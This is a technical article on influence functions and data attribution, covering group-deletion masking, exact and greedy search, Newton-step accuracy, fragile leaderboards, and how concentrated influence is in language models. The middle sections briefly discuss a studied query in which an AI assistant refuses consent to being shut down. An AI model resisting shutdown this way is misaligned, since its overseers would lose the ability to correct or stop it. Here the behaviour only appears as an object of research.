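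In the example, each odd point has a score of $10\times(-1.67)=-16.7$, so the five scores sum to −83.3. The approximations all compute this numerator correctly and differ only in the denominator.

| Estimate for deleting all five | Calculation | Rise in slope |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of plain influence scores | 83.3 / 600 | 0.139 |
| Sum of leverage-corrected scores | 83.3 / 500 | 0.167 |
| Exact | 83.3 / 100 | 0.833 |

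The plain score uses the curvature of all the data. The corrected score subtracts the curvature of the odd point being scored, but still includes that of the other four.

Write $W$ for the removed score, $G$ for the remaining curvature, and $w_i=x_ie_i$ and $c_i=x_i^2$ for one example's share of each. Both $W$ and $G$ are simple sums, but their ratio is not. Adding example $i$ to a group that is already out of the data changes the ratio by

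$$\frac{w_iG+c_iW}{G\,(G-c_i)}.$$

The term $w_iG$ reflects the example's own score. The term $c_iW$ reflects how much example $i$ helped to hold the fitted line in place, which matters more when the group has already removed more score. An example that lies exactly on the fitted line, like the earlier point at $(10,10)$, has $w_i=0$ and no influence of its own, but it can still add to the effect of a group through $c_iW$.

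### Searching for the most influential set

The five odd points are a mild case, because each still has about 24 times the effect of an ordinary point. A developer who read down the ranking would find all five but underestimate their combined effect. Konrad and Kuschnig use "masked" only for a more severe case, in which an example belongs to the most influential set of size $k$ but does not rank in the top $k$ individually.

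Adding five points at $(1,-12)$ is enough to produce this. The slope falls to $40/605=0.066$. Deleting one of the new points raises it by 0.020, while deleting one of the points at $(10,0)$ raises it by only 0.013, so the new points rank as the top five. Deleting all five new points raises the slope to 0.167, but deleting the five at $(10,0)$ raises it to 0.381, the highest slope that any five deletions can produce. Every individual effect is exact, but the top five include none of the points whose joint deletion raises the slope most.

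Checking every group is impractical, since checking every choice of 10 examples from 100 would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second per group. A common shortcut is greedy selection, in which the analyst deletes the most influential example, refits the model and repeats. Refitting reveals some of the masked influence, but greedy selection never restores a deleted point. In this example, it deletes two of the points at $(1,-12)$, then switches to the points at $(10,0)$, and finishes at a slope of 0.211.

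Konrad and Kuschnig show the same failure with only five points. Point A has the largest individual effect, so greedy selection starts with it. But the best group of three is the three leftmost points, which do not include A. Deleting those three makes the fitted line flat. Greedy selection can never find this group because every group it builds contains A.

Their solution uses a method that Werner Dinkelbach published in 1967 for maximizing a ratio. Instead of maximizing $W/G$ directly, guess a value $\eta$ and look for the group that maximizes $W-\eta G$. If $T$ is the total curvature of the data, then $G=T-\sum_{i\in S}c_i$, and

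$$W-\eta G=\sum_{i\in S}(w_i+\eta c_i)-\eta T .$$

The last term is the same for every group, so the best group of size $k$ consists of the $k$ examples with the highest values of $w_i+\eta c_i$. We then calculate the true ratio for that group, which is the best found so far, use it as the next $\eta$, and repeat until the group stops changing. Here $\eta$ is the weight given to curvature when choosing the group.

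To raise the slope in the example, reverse the sign of the scores, so that $w_i=-x_ie_i$.

| Round | $\eta$ | Value at $(1,-12)$ | Value at $(10,0)$ | Five chosen | Rise in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12.1 | 6.6 | $(1,-12)$ | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 12.2 | 16.7 | $(10,0)$ | 0.315 |
| 3 | 0.315 | 12.4 | 38.1 | $(10,0)$ | 0.315 |

The first round, with $\eta=0$, is the ordinary influence ranking. The second finds the best group, and the third confirms it. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the procedure always ends at the best group, because each new ratio after the first round is higher than the last and the number of groups is finite. On small simulated problems, the procedure matched exhaustive search every time. It typically took three rounds and never more than six in their main benchmark. It picked 100,000 examples out of a million in under a fifth of a second.

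The search is this fast because of the formula, which holds for one coefficient fitted by least squares and for any prediction linear in that coefficient. Konrad and Kuschnig extend the method to *partially linear* models, in which other variables affect the outcome in an unknown, possibly complicated way. A flexible method first predicts both $x$ and $y$ from those variables, and the regression uses only what is left over. The search is exact for those leftovers, but it does not repeat the first step after each deletion. If the first step is inaccurate, or if two groups are nearly tied, the chosen group may differ from the one that perfect first-step predictions would give. For several coefficients at once, or for a logistic regression, the effect is no longer a ratio of two sums, and the method would need an approximation.

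### How well do added scores predict group effects?

Influence scores often predict the effect of removing real groups better than these examples suggest. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained logistic regressions on five data sets, covering hospital readmissions, spam, dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and links between chemicals and diseases. For each data set they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. Some groups shared a feature value or formed a cluster, some contained examples with high influence on one test item, and some were random. They removed each group, retrained the model, and compared the actual effect with the sum of the group's influence scores. The rank correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The sums were usually too small, and sometimes much too small, except for groups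 whose removal lowered the test loss.

Koh and colleagues then applied the scores to natural groups. In a collection of sentence pairs written by paid workers, the rank correlation between the summed scores and the actual effects of removing each worker's examples was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence. Retraining without the 35,000 examples from the most prolific worker made the model perform worse overall, as the scores had predicted.

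Part of the high correlation probably comes from the wide range of group sizes, since removing a larger group, such as a quarter of the data, tends to have larger predicted and actual effects. Even with a good correlation across 1,700 groups, the prediction could be badly wrong for the one group a developer cares about. For copies of a single example in a logistic regression, Koh and colleagues show that the summed score is too small by a factor of roughly $1/(1-ch)$, where $h$ is the generalized leverage. As with single examples, the ranking is reliable only if this factor is similar across groups, and clusters in rare directions make it vary. In artificial data, Koh and colleagues also found groups whose predicted effect had the wrong sign.

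Hu and colleagues worked out how the errors arise, starting with a pair. Let $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ be the exact leave-one-out effects of two examples on the prediction at a query $x_q$ in linear regression. Their *cross-leverage*, $h_{ij}=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_j$, measures how much the label of one affects the prediction for the other. Then the joint effect is

$$\Delta_{ij}=\frac{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)(\Delta_i+\Delta_j)-h_{ij}\,x_q^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}(x_ie_j+x_je_i)}{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)-h_{ij}^2}.$$

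With zero cross-leverage this reduces to $\Delta_i+\Delta_j$, and adding the scores is exact. Otherwise, the term $h_{ij}^2$ shrinks the denominator and so inflates the joint effect, which Hu and colleagues call amplification. This happens with near-duplicates. The second term in the numerator can also offset the first, so that deleting both examples has less effect than deleting one of them. They call this cancellation. It needs at least two coefficients, because in the one-coefficient formula, adding an example whose score has the same sign as the group's always increases the effect.

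Greedy selection with refitting can handle cancellation because refitting the model after the first deletion reveals that deleting the second example would undo some of the gain. Hu and colleagues prove that the greedy method finds the best pair in such cases if that pair includes the single most influential example. The method fails, for the reason already described, when the best group is a cluster of similar examples and a different example ranks first.

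In their experiments, greedy selection with refitting still beat picking the top $k$ from one ranking at every group size tested. The models were a linear regression predicting the strength of concrete, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms, and a small two-layer neural network that classified handwritten digits. For the network, they averaged results over five training runs and used an approximation to reduce the computation needed for retraining after each selection.

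### Newton steps

The one-step Newton estimate from the last section extends to a whole group by recalculating the Hessian without it:

$$\hat\theta_{-S}\approx\hat\theta+H_{-S}^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

The influence function has the same form as the Newton step but uses the Hessian $H$ of all the data. The Newton step is exact for least squares. In the five-outlier example, it divides 83.3 by 100. Koh and colleagues found that the Newton step was also very accurate for most of their logistic regressions, but they left open why.

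Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, a study first released in December 2025, supply much of the answer. Earlier guarantees required the loss to curve strongly everywhere, which logistic loss does not do. Rubinstein and Hopkins need this only near the point where the Newton step lands, along with a Hessian that changes slowly on the way there. They then calculate error rates for a logistic regression with $n$ examples and $d$ normally distributed features, where $d$ and the number of deletions $k$ are both well below $\sqrt n$. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the typical errors for a random group are

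$$\text{Newton step: }\frac{kd}{n^2},\qquad \text{gap between influence function and Newton step: }\frac{k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{n^2}.$$

With 500 features and five deletions, the gap between the two methods is about ten times the Newton step's error, ignoring constant factors, so nearly all of the influence function's error comes from using the old Hessian. The Newton step's advantage is less general for the worst possible group of deletions, where its error is of order $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ and the gap is of order $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$. The Newton step is still clearly more accurate if there are many more features than deletions, but if there are many more deletions than features, both quantities are of order $k^2/n^2$ and the rates don't show which method is more accurate.

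Rubinstein and Hopkins also propose an improvement to additive scores that takes little computation. They multiply the sum of the leverage-corrected scores (their rescaled influence functions) by $n/(n-k)$, because deleting a random $k$ examples removes about $k/n$ of the curvature in every direction. For random deletions from simulated data and from a set of film reviews, this brought the errors close to those of the Newton step. It would do little about masking. In the five-outlier example, the factor is $105/100$, which raises the estimate from 0.167 to 0.175 when the true value is 0.833. Normally distributed features rarely produce a tight cluster far from the other points, so the error rates apply to data in which this kind of masking hardly occurs.

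### How little data can reverse a conclusion?

In 2020 the statisticians and economists Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager asked how small a share of the data one would have to drop to reverse a study's conclusion. In an influential trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households), dropping 15 of over 16,500 households turned the result into a statistically significant one of the opposite sign. Because trying every group of 16 households, at one second each, would take over $10^{46}$ years, Broderick and her colleagues instead rank the examples by influence score, take the top ones up to a limit such as 1% of the data, and add up their scores to predict whether the conclusion would change. The analyst can then check the prediction by refitting without those examples.

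If the conclusion changes after refitting without the selected group, it is certainly fragile, however rough the method that found the group. If it doesn't change, there may still be a group that would change it but that the ranking missed because of masking. Huang and colleagues built several data sets where this happens. In one, 1,000 points follow a falling line and ten points far to the right follow a higher one, also falling. The fitted slope is 0.52 with all the data and −0.99 without the ten. Ranking points by either plain scores or exact single-deletion effects selected a mixture of ordinary and outlying points, and dropping that mixture left the slope positive. Greedy selection with refitting picked exactly the ten. It passed every test they ran on simulated and real data, and they could make it fail only with artificial arrangements of points.

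That result differs from the greedy failures that Konrad and Kuschnig report because the two studies set different targets. Huang and colleagues count any small group that reverses the sign as a success, since an analyst would worry almost as much about three decisive households as about two. Konrad and Kuschnig look for the group of each size with the largest effect. When they reanalyzed seven microcredit trials, greedy selection usually came close to the largest possible effect but often picked different households from those in the most influential group. In the Mongolian trial, one early choice kept the greedy result well below the maximum from then on. Greedy selection is probably good enough for checking whether a conclusion is fragile, but attribution is more demanding because its purpose is to identify the examples.

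Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, applied the test to public rankings of language models. On the website Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns the votes into a ranking by giving each model a score $\theta$ such that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

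The ranking is fitted by logistic regression, so influence scores are easy to compute. The study used them to choose which votes to drop, then refitted the ranking without those votes.

Dropping two of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. In those two votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it rose from second place to first, past another version of GPT-4. Both votes are "confidently wrong" examples like those in the last section, because the fitted scores predicted that GPT-4 would win easily.

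| Ranking | Votes or games dropped to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by a language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

A small number in this table may reflect a near tie, in which two votes can change the order while barely affecting the scores. The leading models were almost tied, and a pair's order tends to be more fragile when the gap between their scores is small. Huang and colleagues attribute the sturdier result for MT-bench to its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, though it also ranks only six models, which may leave wider gaps. The researchers found no consistent difference between human and language-model judges.

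Developers also use the Bradley–Terry model to train reward models, which score a language model's replies during fine-tuning. A few odd preferences could in principle influence a reward model too, particularly for behavior on which the preference data are evenly split. However, the study tested only rankings, and its results may not apply to reward models, which are neural networks with far more parameters than a leaderboard.

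### From linear models to neural networks

Nearly all the exact results on masking concern models whose loss has a single minimum. The deletion identity and the proofs of amplification and cancellation hold for least squares. Koh and colleagues tested only logistic regression, and the guarantee that a Newton step lands near the fully retrained model requires a convex loss. For neural networks, the main direct evidence here comes from Hu and colleagues' small digit classifier, where refitting between selections found more influential groups. This result is expected if the examples interact, but it does not show how large the interactions are in a language model, which can be measured only by removing whole groups and retraining.

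*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses no Hessian and treats the trained network as a black box whose output depends on which examples were in its training set. It examines how well a sum of individual contributions can predict that output when the training set is a random subset of the data. In theory, this prediction can be badly wrong. Suppose a network classifies a test item correctly whenever more than half of a group of related examples are present. If the data contain five such examples, deleting one or two has no effect, but deleting a third flips the answer.

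Some of this masking comes from the choice of behavior function. Suppose that the log-odds of refusing a request are 6, and that each of five similar training examples contributes 2. Deleting one example lowers the probability of refusal from 99.8% to 98.2%, while deleting all five lowers it to 1.8%. The five individual effects on probability add up to about 8 percentage points, although the joint effect is 98, whereas the individual effects on log-odds add up exactly to the joint effect. Saunshi and colleagues prove this more generally for a model in which the log-odds depend linearly on how many related examples are present, and suggest that it helps explain why earlier researchers predicted log-odds more successfully than probabilities. Using log-odds does not remove masking that comes from shared leverage, though. In the five-outlier example, the sum of the individual effects is wrong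 by a factor of five even though nothing saturates.

They also measured how well sums predict the outputs of real networks, using 1,000 test items and taking the output to be the log of the ratio between the probability of the correct label and that of its closest rival. For almost half the items, the best additive prediction left less than a tenth of the average squared output unexplained. The fit was much worse near the decision boundary, though the measure exaggerates the difference because it divides the error by the average squared output, which is small there. If the pattern holds for language models, additive scores would be least reliable for borderline requests, where developers often want to know why the model refused.

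Good predictions on random subsets are also weak evidence about near-duplicates. If each example has a 90% chance of being in the training set, all five members of a family will be missing from only one subset in 100,000. A sum of individual scores could predict the results for almost every subset correctly and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing the whole family. Hu and colleagues raise a related objection to the linear datamodeling score, a common benchmark that rates attribution methods by how well their summed scores predict the outputs of models trained on subsets. A method may do well on this benchmark because its scores suit an additive prediction, without being better at finding groups that act together. For a corpus full of near-copies, it is probably safer to cluster the examples by their gradients first, then delete whole clusters and retrain.

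## How concentrated are influence scores in language models?

Influence scores in language models are highly concentrated. In the first large-scale measurement, the top 1% of pretraining sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence on each reply. But the highest scores were small, and most replies appear to be influenced by a great many sequences. Almost all the measurements concern pretraining, and few are relevant to refusals learned in fine-tuning.

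### A scan of five million sequences

Grosse and colleagues asked whether a model's reply depends mainly on a few training sequences or on many. They studied four pretrained models, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and treated each passage of 512 tokens as one training example. Scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they scored an unfiltered sample of just over 5 million passages. Scoring only passages that share words with the query, which they also tried, takes less compute but would have distorted the distribution of scores.

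For most queries, the 500 highest scores followed a power law, in which each doubling of the score cuts the number of sequences above it by the same factor. This fitted better than six other distributions, but the lognormal was not among them. A lognormal can look much the same as a power law over a short range, so the exact shape of the tail remains uncertain.

The exponent $\alpha$ of a power law sets how quickly high scores become rare. For the query in which an AI assistant refuses consent to being shut down, Grosse and colleagues report an exponent of 2.28 and an infinite variance. Their printed formula contradicts this. It makes the share of tail scores above $x$ equal to

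$$\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the score at which the tail begins. Under that formula, the variance is infinite only if $\alpha$ is 2 or less. But they also state that the $n$th moment (the average of the $n$th power of the scores) is infinite when $\alpha$ is below $n+1$. That rule is correct if $\alpha$ is the exponent of the probability density, $p(x)\propto x^{-\alpha}$, in which case the share above $x$ is $(x/x_{\min})^{-(\alpha-1)}$.

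| For an exponent of 2.28 | If it belongs to the density | If the printed formula is right |
|---|---|---|
| Tail scores above twice the cutoff | 41% | 21% |
| Tail scores above ten times the cutoff | 5% | 0.5% |
| Typical ratio of the 1st score to the 100th | 37 | 8 |
| Variance | infinite | finite |

They probably meant the density, because they also require $\alpha$ to be greater than 1, which only the density needs. The claim of infinite variance then holds for the shutdown query and two others with exponents of 2.1 and 2.57. The remaining queries had lighter tails, typically with an infinite third or fourth moment.

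### What a heavy tail does to averages and rankings

In practice, infinite variance means that the measured variance of influence scores tends to keep growing as more sequences are scanned, because occasionally a new sequence scores far above all the earlier ones. The variance over any finite corpus is still finite.

Averages are a poor summary of such scores. In the curve fitted to the shutdown query, the average tail score is 2.7 times the median, and only about one in seven tail sequences scores above it. Halving the sampling error of that average would take about 24 times as many sequences, rather than the usual four times.

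The typical score at rank $k$ is proportional to $k^{-1/(\alpha-1)}$, or $k^{-0.78}$ for the shutdown query. The first sequence therefore scores about 1.7 times as high as the second and six times as high as the tenth. Farther down, the scores are closer together, and the 100th is less than 1% above the 101st. A small error in the scores could completely reshuffle the lower ranks while leaving the first few in place.

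The top of the list also depends on how much of the corpus the researchers searched. On the same curve, a search ten times as large would typically find a top score six times as high. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the corpus and thought they had probably missed more influential sequences. The scene in which Hal pleads with its crew may well not be the most influential text in the largest model's training data.

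### Counting only the positive scores

The 12% to 52% range comes from the 22-billion-parameter model. If every sequence had the same score, the top 1% would hold 1% of the total. But 1% of five million sequences is 50,000, so even a 52% share doesn't necessarily mean that a handful of texts determined the reply.

The share also leaves out every sequence with a negative score. Suppose 100 sequences score +10 each, and another 9,900 have random effects on the model, half scoring +1 and half −1. The 100 sequences hold 1,000 of the 5,950 points of positive score, or 17%. But the small scores cancel out, so the 100 sequences account for the entire net total. Grosse and colleagues suspected that their measure understates concentration for this reason, and knew of no good way to correct it.

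Negative scores can also make the share misleading in the opposite direction. If another 100 sequences score −10, the top positive sequences still hold 17% of the positive total, but the net total is now zero. The percentage measures how unequal the positive scores are, not the fraction of a reply that the top sequences explain.

### Small scores and many sources

The absolute size of the scores suggests that most replies depend on many training sequences. Grosse and colleagues scaled the scores so that a score of 1 predicts that one more copy of the sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 1 nat, making the reply about 2.7 times as likely. In their plots of eight queries for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. A reply of several sentences contains far more than 1 nat of information. If a reply contained 50 nats and the scores simply added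 up, it would take 500 sequences scoring 0.1 to account for the reply.

They concluded that the replies came from many training examples collectively. The scores alone can't rule out masking by near-duplicates, but the top lists often contained quite varied texts, so masking is unlikely to explain the results for most of the queries.

Scores above 1 do occur in smaller models. In one query, a user asks for false information and the assistant answers that Justin Bieber is the prime minister of Canada and that Nickelback is the official government band. For the 810-million-parameter model, a passage about Nickelback's Grammy nomination scored 2.57, which predicts that one more copy would make the reply 13 times as likely. Most of that influence came from words the passage shares with the reply. For the 52-billion-parameter model, an influential passage satirizing Brexit border controls scored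 only 0.096.

All these scores are for pretrained models, although many of the replies came from an assistant that had also been fine-tuned. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the scores as showing which texts made a reply part of the model's repertoire before fine-tuning. The finished assistant may have refused to be shut down, rather than agreeing, mostly because of fine-tuning data, which they did not score.

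### Influence that sits on one or two tokens

Some of the highest-scoring sequences seemed to have nothing to do with the query. Grosse and colleagues noticed that in many of these, nearly all the influence came from very few tokens. Since gradients add up over tokens, a sequence's influence score splits into token scores $a_1,\dots,a_T$. They measured how unevenly the influence was distributed with the ratio

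$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert_2}{\lVert a\rVert_1}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t |a_t|},$$

and marked a sequence as spurious if the ratio was above 2/3.

The ratio is 1 if a single token carries all the influence, and $1/\sqrt m$ if $m$ tokens share it equally. That is 0.71 for two tokens, 0.58 for three, and 0.04 for 512. The filter therefore removes only extreme cases, in which one or two tokens carry nearly all the influence. One very surprising token may act like an example that a logistic regression model confidently misclassifies.

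Grosse and colleagues left open whether such sequences reflect errors in the method or real influence. They generally show the highest-scoring sequence that passes the filter, so their printed examples look more relevant than the raw rankings would. They describe the filter only when discussing these examples, so the power-law fits presumably include the sequences it would remove, and those sequences could account for some of the measured concentration.

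The token scores are only a rough guide to which words matter. The gradient at one token also depends on the words around it, and a network may gather information from a whole sentence at a punctuation mark. A sequence could fail the test because its influence passes through one token, even if the model learned from the full passage.

### Factual and reasoning questions

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the measurement on two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each against 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions involved doing simple arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation. To compare replies of different lengths, they divided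 each score by the number of nats in the reply.

The influence scores of the top 500 documents again followed power laws. Ruis and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of the rank and report its slope. A steeper slope means greater concentration.

| Questions | 7B, answered correctly | 7B, answered wrongly | 35B, answered correctly | 35B, answered wrongly |
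|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −0.36 | −0.33 | −0.36 | −0.38 |
| Factual | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.32 | −0.34 |

A rank slope of $-s$ corresponds to a density exponent of $1+1/s$, which is the kind of exponent Grosse and colleagues use. The average slopes in the table therefore correspond to exponents between 3.6 and 4.1. These tails are lighter than the shutdown query's, whose exponent of 2.28 corresponds to a rank slope of −0.78. With a slope of −0.36, the first document scores only about five times as high as the 100th, compared with 37 times for the shutdown query. The top 5% of the positively scored documents held about 20% of the positive influence.

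For the 35-billion-parameter model, the slopes showed slightly more concentrated influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, although one might expect a factual answer to depend on a few documents that contain the fact and a reasoning answer to draw on many. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times before it memorizes it, which would spread the influence over many documents. The absolute scores were usually lower for reasoning questions, so the model relied less on any single document when answering them, even though the top documents held a larger share of the total.

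Noise is another possible explanation. The steepest slope, −0.45, was for a question about the line through the points (41, 23) and (18, 92). The top-ranked document for that question was a web page about when a 1946 lunar eclipse was visible from Rawaki, an island in Kiribati. Ruis and colleagues suspected that the page ranked first because it had a large gradient, regardless of the query. No other unrelated document ranked first, but they noticed irrelevant documents more often in the larger model's rankings than in the smaller model's.

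They doubted that noise could explain the whole difference, since it should affect factual and reasoning questions equally. But the genuine scores were lower for reasoning questions, so the same amount of noise would be larger relative to those scores and make the slope steeper. The difference is also small. For the larger model, the slopes differ by 0.04 for both correct and wrong answers, and for the smaller model the difference disappears when correct and wrong answers are combined. The difference is therefore weak evidence about how models reason.

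Arithmetic and factual questions differed more clearly in how much the rankings for different questions overlapped. Scores for two arithmetic questions, $(5-3)\times12$ and $(4-2)\times15$, correlated at 0.94 across the 5 million documents, while the correlation was near zero for most pairs of factual questions. Documents that rank at the top for several queries are therefore not always outliers, because the queries may require the same procedure.

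### Fine-tuning data and refusals

Much less evidence exists for fine-tuning, where developers usually teach a model to refuse. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, report concentration for both stages of training. Their method assigns the training examples to overlapping random subsets and learns small adjustments to the model's internal activations that imitate the effect of training on each subset. It then looks for example scores $w$ that add up to the subset effects $y$:

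$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\;\tfrac12\lVert y-Mw\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

where the matrix $M$ records which examples are in which subset.

The largest case had 1,000 subsets and about 11.4 million examples, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit equally well. The penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$ resolves this by favoring solutions in which most scores are exactly zero. The table gives the results, including the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all examples have equal scores and close to 1 if a few examples account for nearly all of the total. FLAN, Alpaca and Tulu are general collections of instructions with answers, and SafeRLHF contains safe and unsafe answers to sensitive requests.

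| Training data | Scores equal to zero | Gini coefficient | Share held by top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, four models | nearly 100% | 0.99–1.00 | 100% |
| FLAN | 67% | 0.80 | 82% |
| Alpaca | 68% | 0.89 | 90% |
| Tulu | 60% | 0.78 | 80% |
| SafeRLHF | 68% | 0.12 | 18% |

For pretraining, the method typically gave nonzero scores to between 53 and 56 examples per query, out of more than a million. Dagli and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty enforces this sparsity, but they also use the concentration of the scores to support their assumption that influence is sparse, which is circular. Scores are less concentrated for the three instruction collections than for pretraining. This difference may be real, but the penalty affects those scores too.

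The SafeRLHF figures are the most relevant to refusals, but they are inconsistent. If 68% of the scores are zero, the other 32% make up the entire total, so the top 10% must account for at least 31% of it, not 18%. The Gini coefficient would also have to be at least 0.68. The low figures may describe only the nonzero scores, but until the discrepancy is resolved, the row doesn't show whether influence on safety behavior is concentrated or spread out.

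Other work on refusals and harmful behavior has mostly addressed different questions. The 200 pairs that Habibi and colleagues scored are too few to measure concentration, since the top 1% would be two pairs. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found that the importance of harmful examples varies gradually, with no sharp division between a decisive few and the rest. For refusals, there is still no counterpart to the pretraining scans. Such a study would need a large fine-tuning set, many refusal queries, and a method that does not impose sparsity.

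### Concentrated scores, concentrated effects and relevant examples

The scans show that influence scores are concentrated in a few examples, but not that removing those examples would change the model's behavior or that their content explains it. A developer would have to retrain the model without the examples to measure their effect, and read them to judge whether they are relevant.

An influence score can understate or overstate an example's effect on the model. The lone Welsh request described earlier had a plain influence score of zero, although it alone determined how the model treated Welsh. In the pretraining tests by Dagli and colleagues, about 55 examples accounted for the entire score for a typical query, but predictions made by summing the scores had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.16 with the results of training on different subsets, so they explained less than 3% of the variation.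 *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on safety refusals and found that deleting or upweighting those at either end of the ranking had weak and inconsistent effects.

How relevant the most influential documents are depends on the kind of question. Ruis and colleagues divided the scores by gradient length to reduce noise, then searched the top 500 documents for the answers to their questions. They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7% and zero. The top documents for questions about slopes were often still relevant, because they explained how to calculate a slope or contained code for doing so.

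Sindlinger and colleagues tested relevance under more controlled conditions. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a statement linking two entities, and trained one model on a corpus that included sentences with that property and another on the same corpus without them. If only the first model learned the construction or fact, they could attribute the difference to the removed sentences and check whether those sentences received high influence scores. They used small models and rescaled the gradients to equal length. The top-scored examples were relevant on average, but not all of them contained the construction or fact in question, and the proportion that did varied with the property, model size and scoring method.

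## Does normalizing the scores remove the outliers?

Normalizing influence scores removes most of the outliers that rank near the top for unrelated queries. *Relative influence* does this by dividing each score by a measure of how much the training example moves the whole model. This favors examples with an effect specific to the query over those with a large effect. The resulting rankings are more plausible, but an example can rank first even if removing it would hardly change the behavior.

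### Influence for a fixed change to the model

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, asked which training example could change a prediction most if the model as a whole may change only by a fixed amount. Giving example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by about $\epsilon v$, where $v=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, and changes the behavior function by about $\epsilon I_f(z)$. If the parameters may move no farther than a distance $\delta$, the weight can be at most $\delta/\lVert v\rVert$. The largest change in behavior the example can produce is then

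$$\delta\,\frac{|I_f(z)|}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\rVert}.$$

Since $\delta$ is the same for every example, only the fraction affects the ranking. An outlier that moves the parameters 100 times as far as an ordinary example gets a hundredth of the weight.

The second version limits the change in the model's predictions instead of its parameters. It caps the expected squared change in the loss, averaged over labels drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. That quantity is approximately $\epsilon^2 s(z)$, where $s(z)$ is the size of the example's self-influence, so the score becomes

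$$\frac{|I_f(z)|}{\sqrt{s(z)}},\qquad s(z)=\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The first version depends on the units of the inputs, so measuring one of them in meters instead of kilometers can change the ranking. The second version does not have this problem. Barshan and colleagues found that the two produced similar lists in practice.

Both versions replace a projection with a cosine. The ordinary score is the dot product $\nabla f\cdot v$, which grows with the length of $v$. Dividing by $\lVert v\rVert$ leaves $\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and $\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ is the same for every training example. Suppose the query direction is $(1,0)$ and two training examples move the parameters by $(10,10)$ and $(1,0)$. Their dot products with the query are 10 and 1, but their cosines are about 0.71 and 1, so normalizing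 reverses their order.

| Parameter change | Projection | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 10 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The first example scores higher by projection, although it moves the model as far in a direction irrelevant to the query as in the relevant one. The second scores higher by cosine.

Dividing by $\sqrt{s(z)}$ also gives a cosine, but with lengths and angles defined by the inverse Hessian. In linear regression, this score ranks examples by the size of Cook's correlation $\rho$ between the predictions at the query and at the example. The score drops the factor $dD_i$, which let the same odd examples rank high for every query.

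### Overlap between lists

Barshan and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs of ten kinds of object. For each of 10,000 test images, they listed the five training images with the highest positive influence. With ordinary scores, the lists contained 4,869 different images, and the model gave those images' labels an average probability of 0.511. With relative influence, the lists contained about 26,400 different images, and their labels' average probability was between 0.91 and 0.93.

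Less overlap does not by itself make the lists better, since choosing five images at random for each query would produce about 31,600 different images. The content of the lists is better evidence. When a network that guesses the language of a surname classified "Vasyukov" as Russian, ranking the training names by ordinary scores gave Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Bakai" and "Jugai". Ranking them by relative influence gave "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and other names ending in "kov".

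For each of 100 test images, Barshan and colleagues also retrained a classifier of handwritten digits without the top-ranked training example. Removing the top example by ordinary influence changed the loss on the test image by 0.0106 on average, compared with about 0.0085 for relative influence, but it moved the parameters about ten times as far. The examples chosen by relative influence therefore had about four-fifths of the effect on the test image, with far smaller side effects on the model.

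The length of a gradient sometimes has little to do with the example. In *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn to generate images by removing noise. Training picks a random noise level for each image, and gradients tended to be longer at noisier levels. They took 500 images with scores near zero and recomputed each score at the noise level that gave the image its longest gradient. These images rose an average of 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000. When they scaled all gradients to the same length, the share of distinct images in the top-ten lists for a celebrity photograph dataset rose from 31% to 96%.

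### The low-loss penalty

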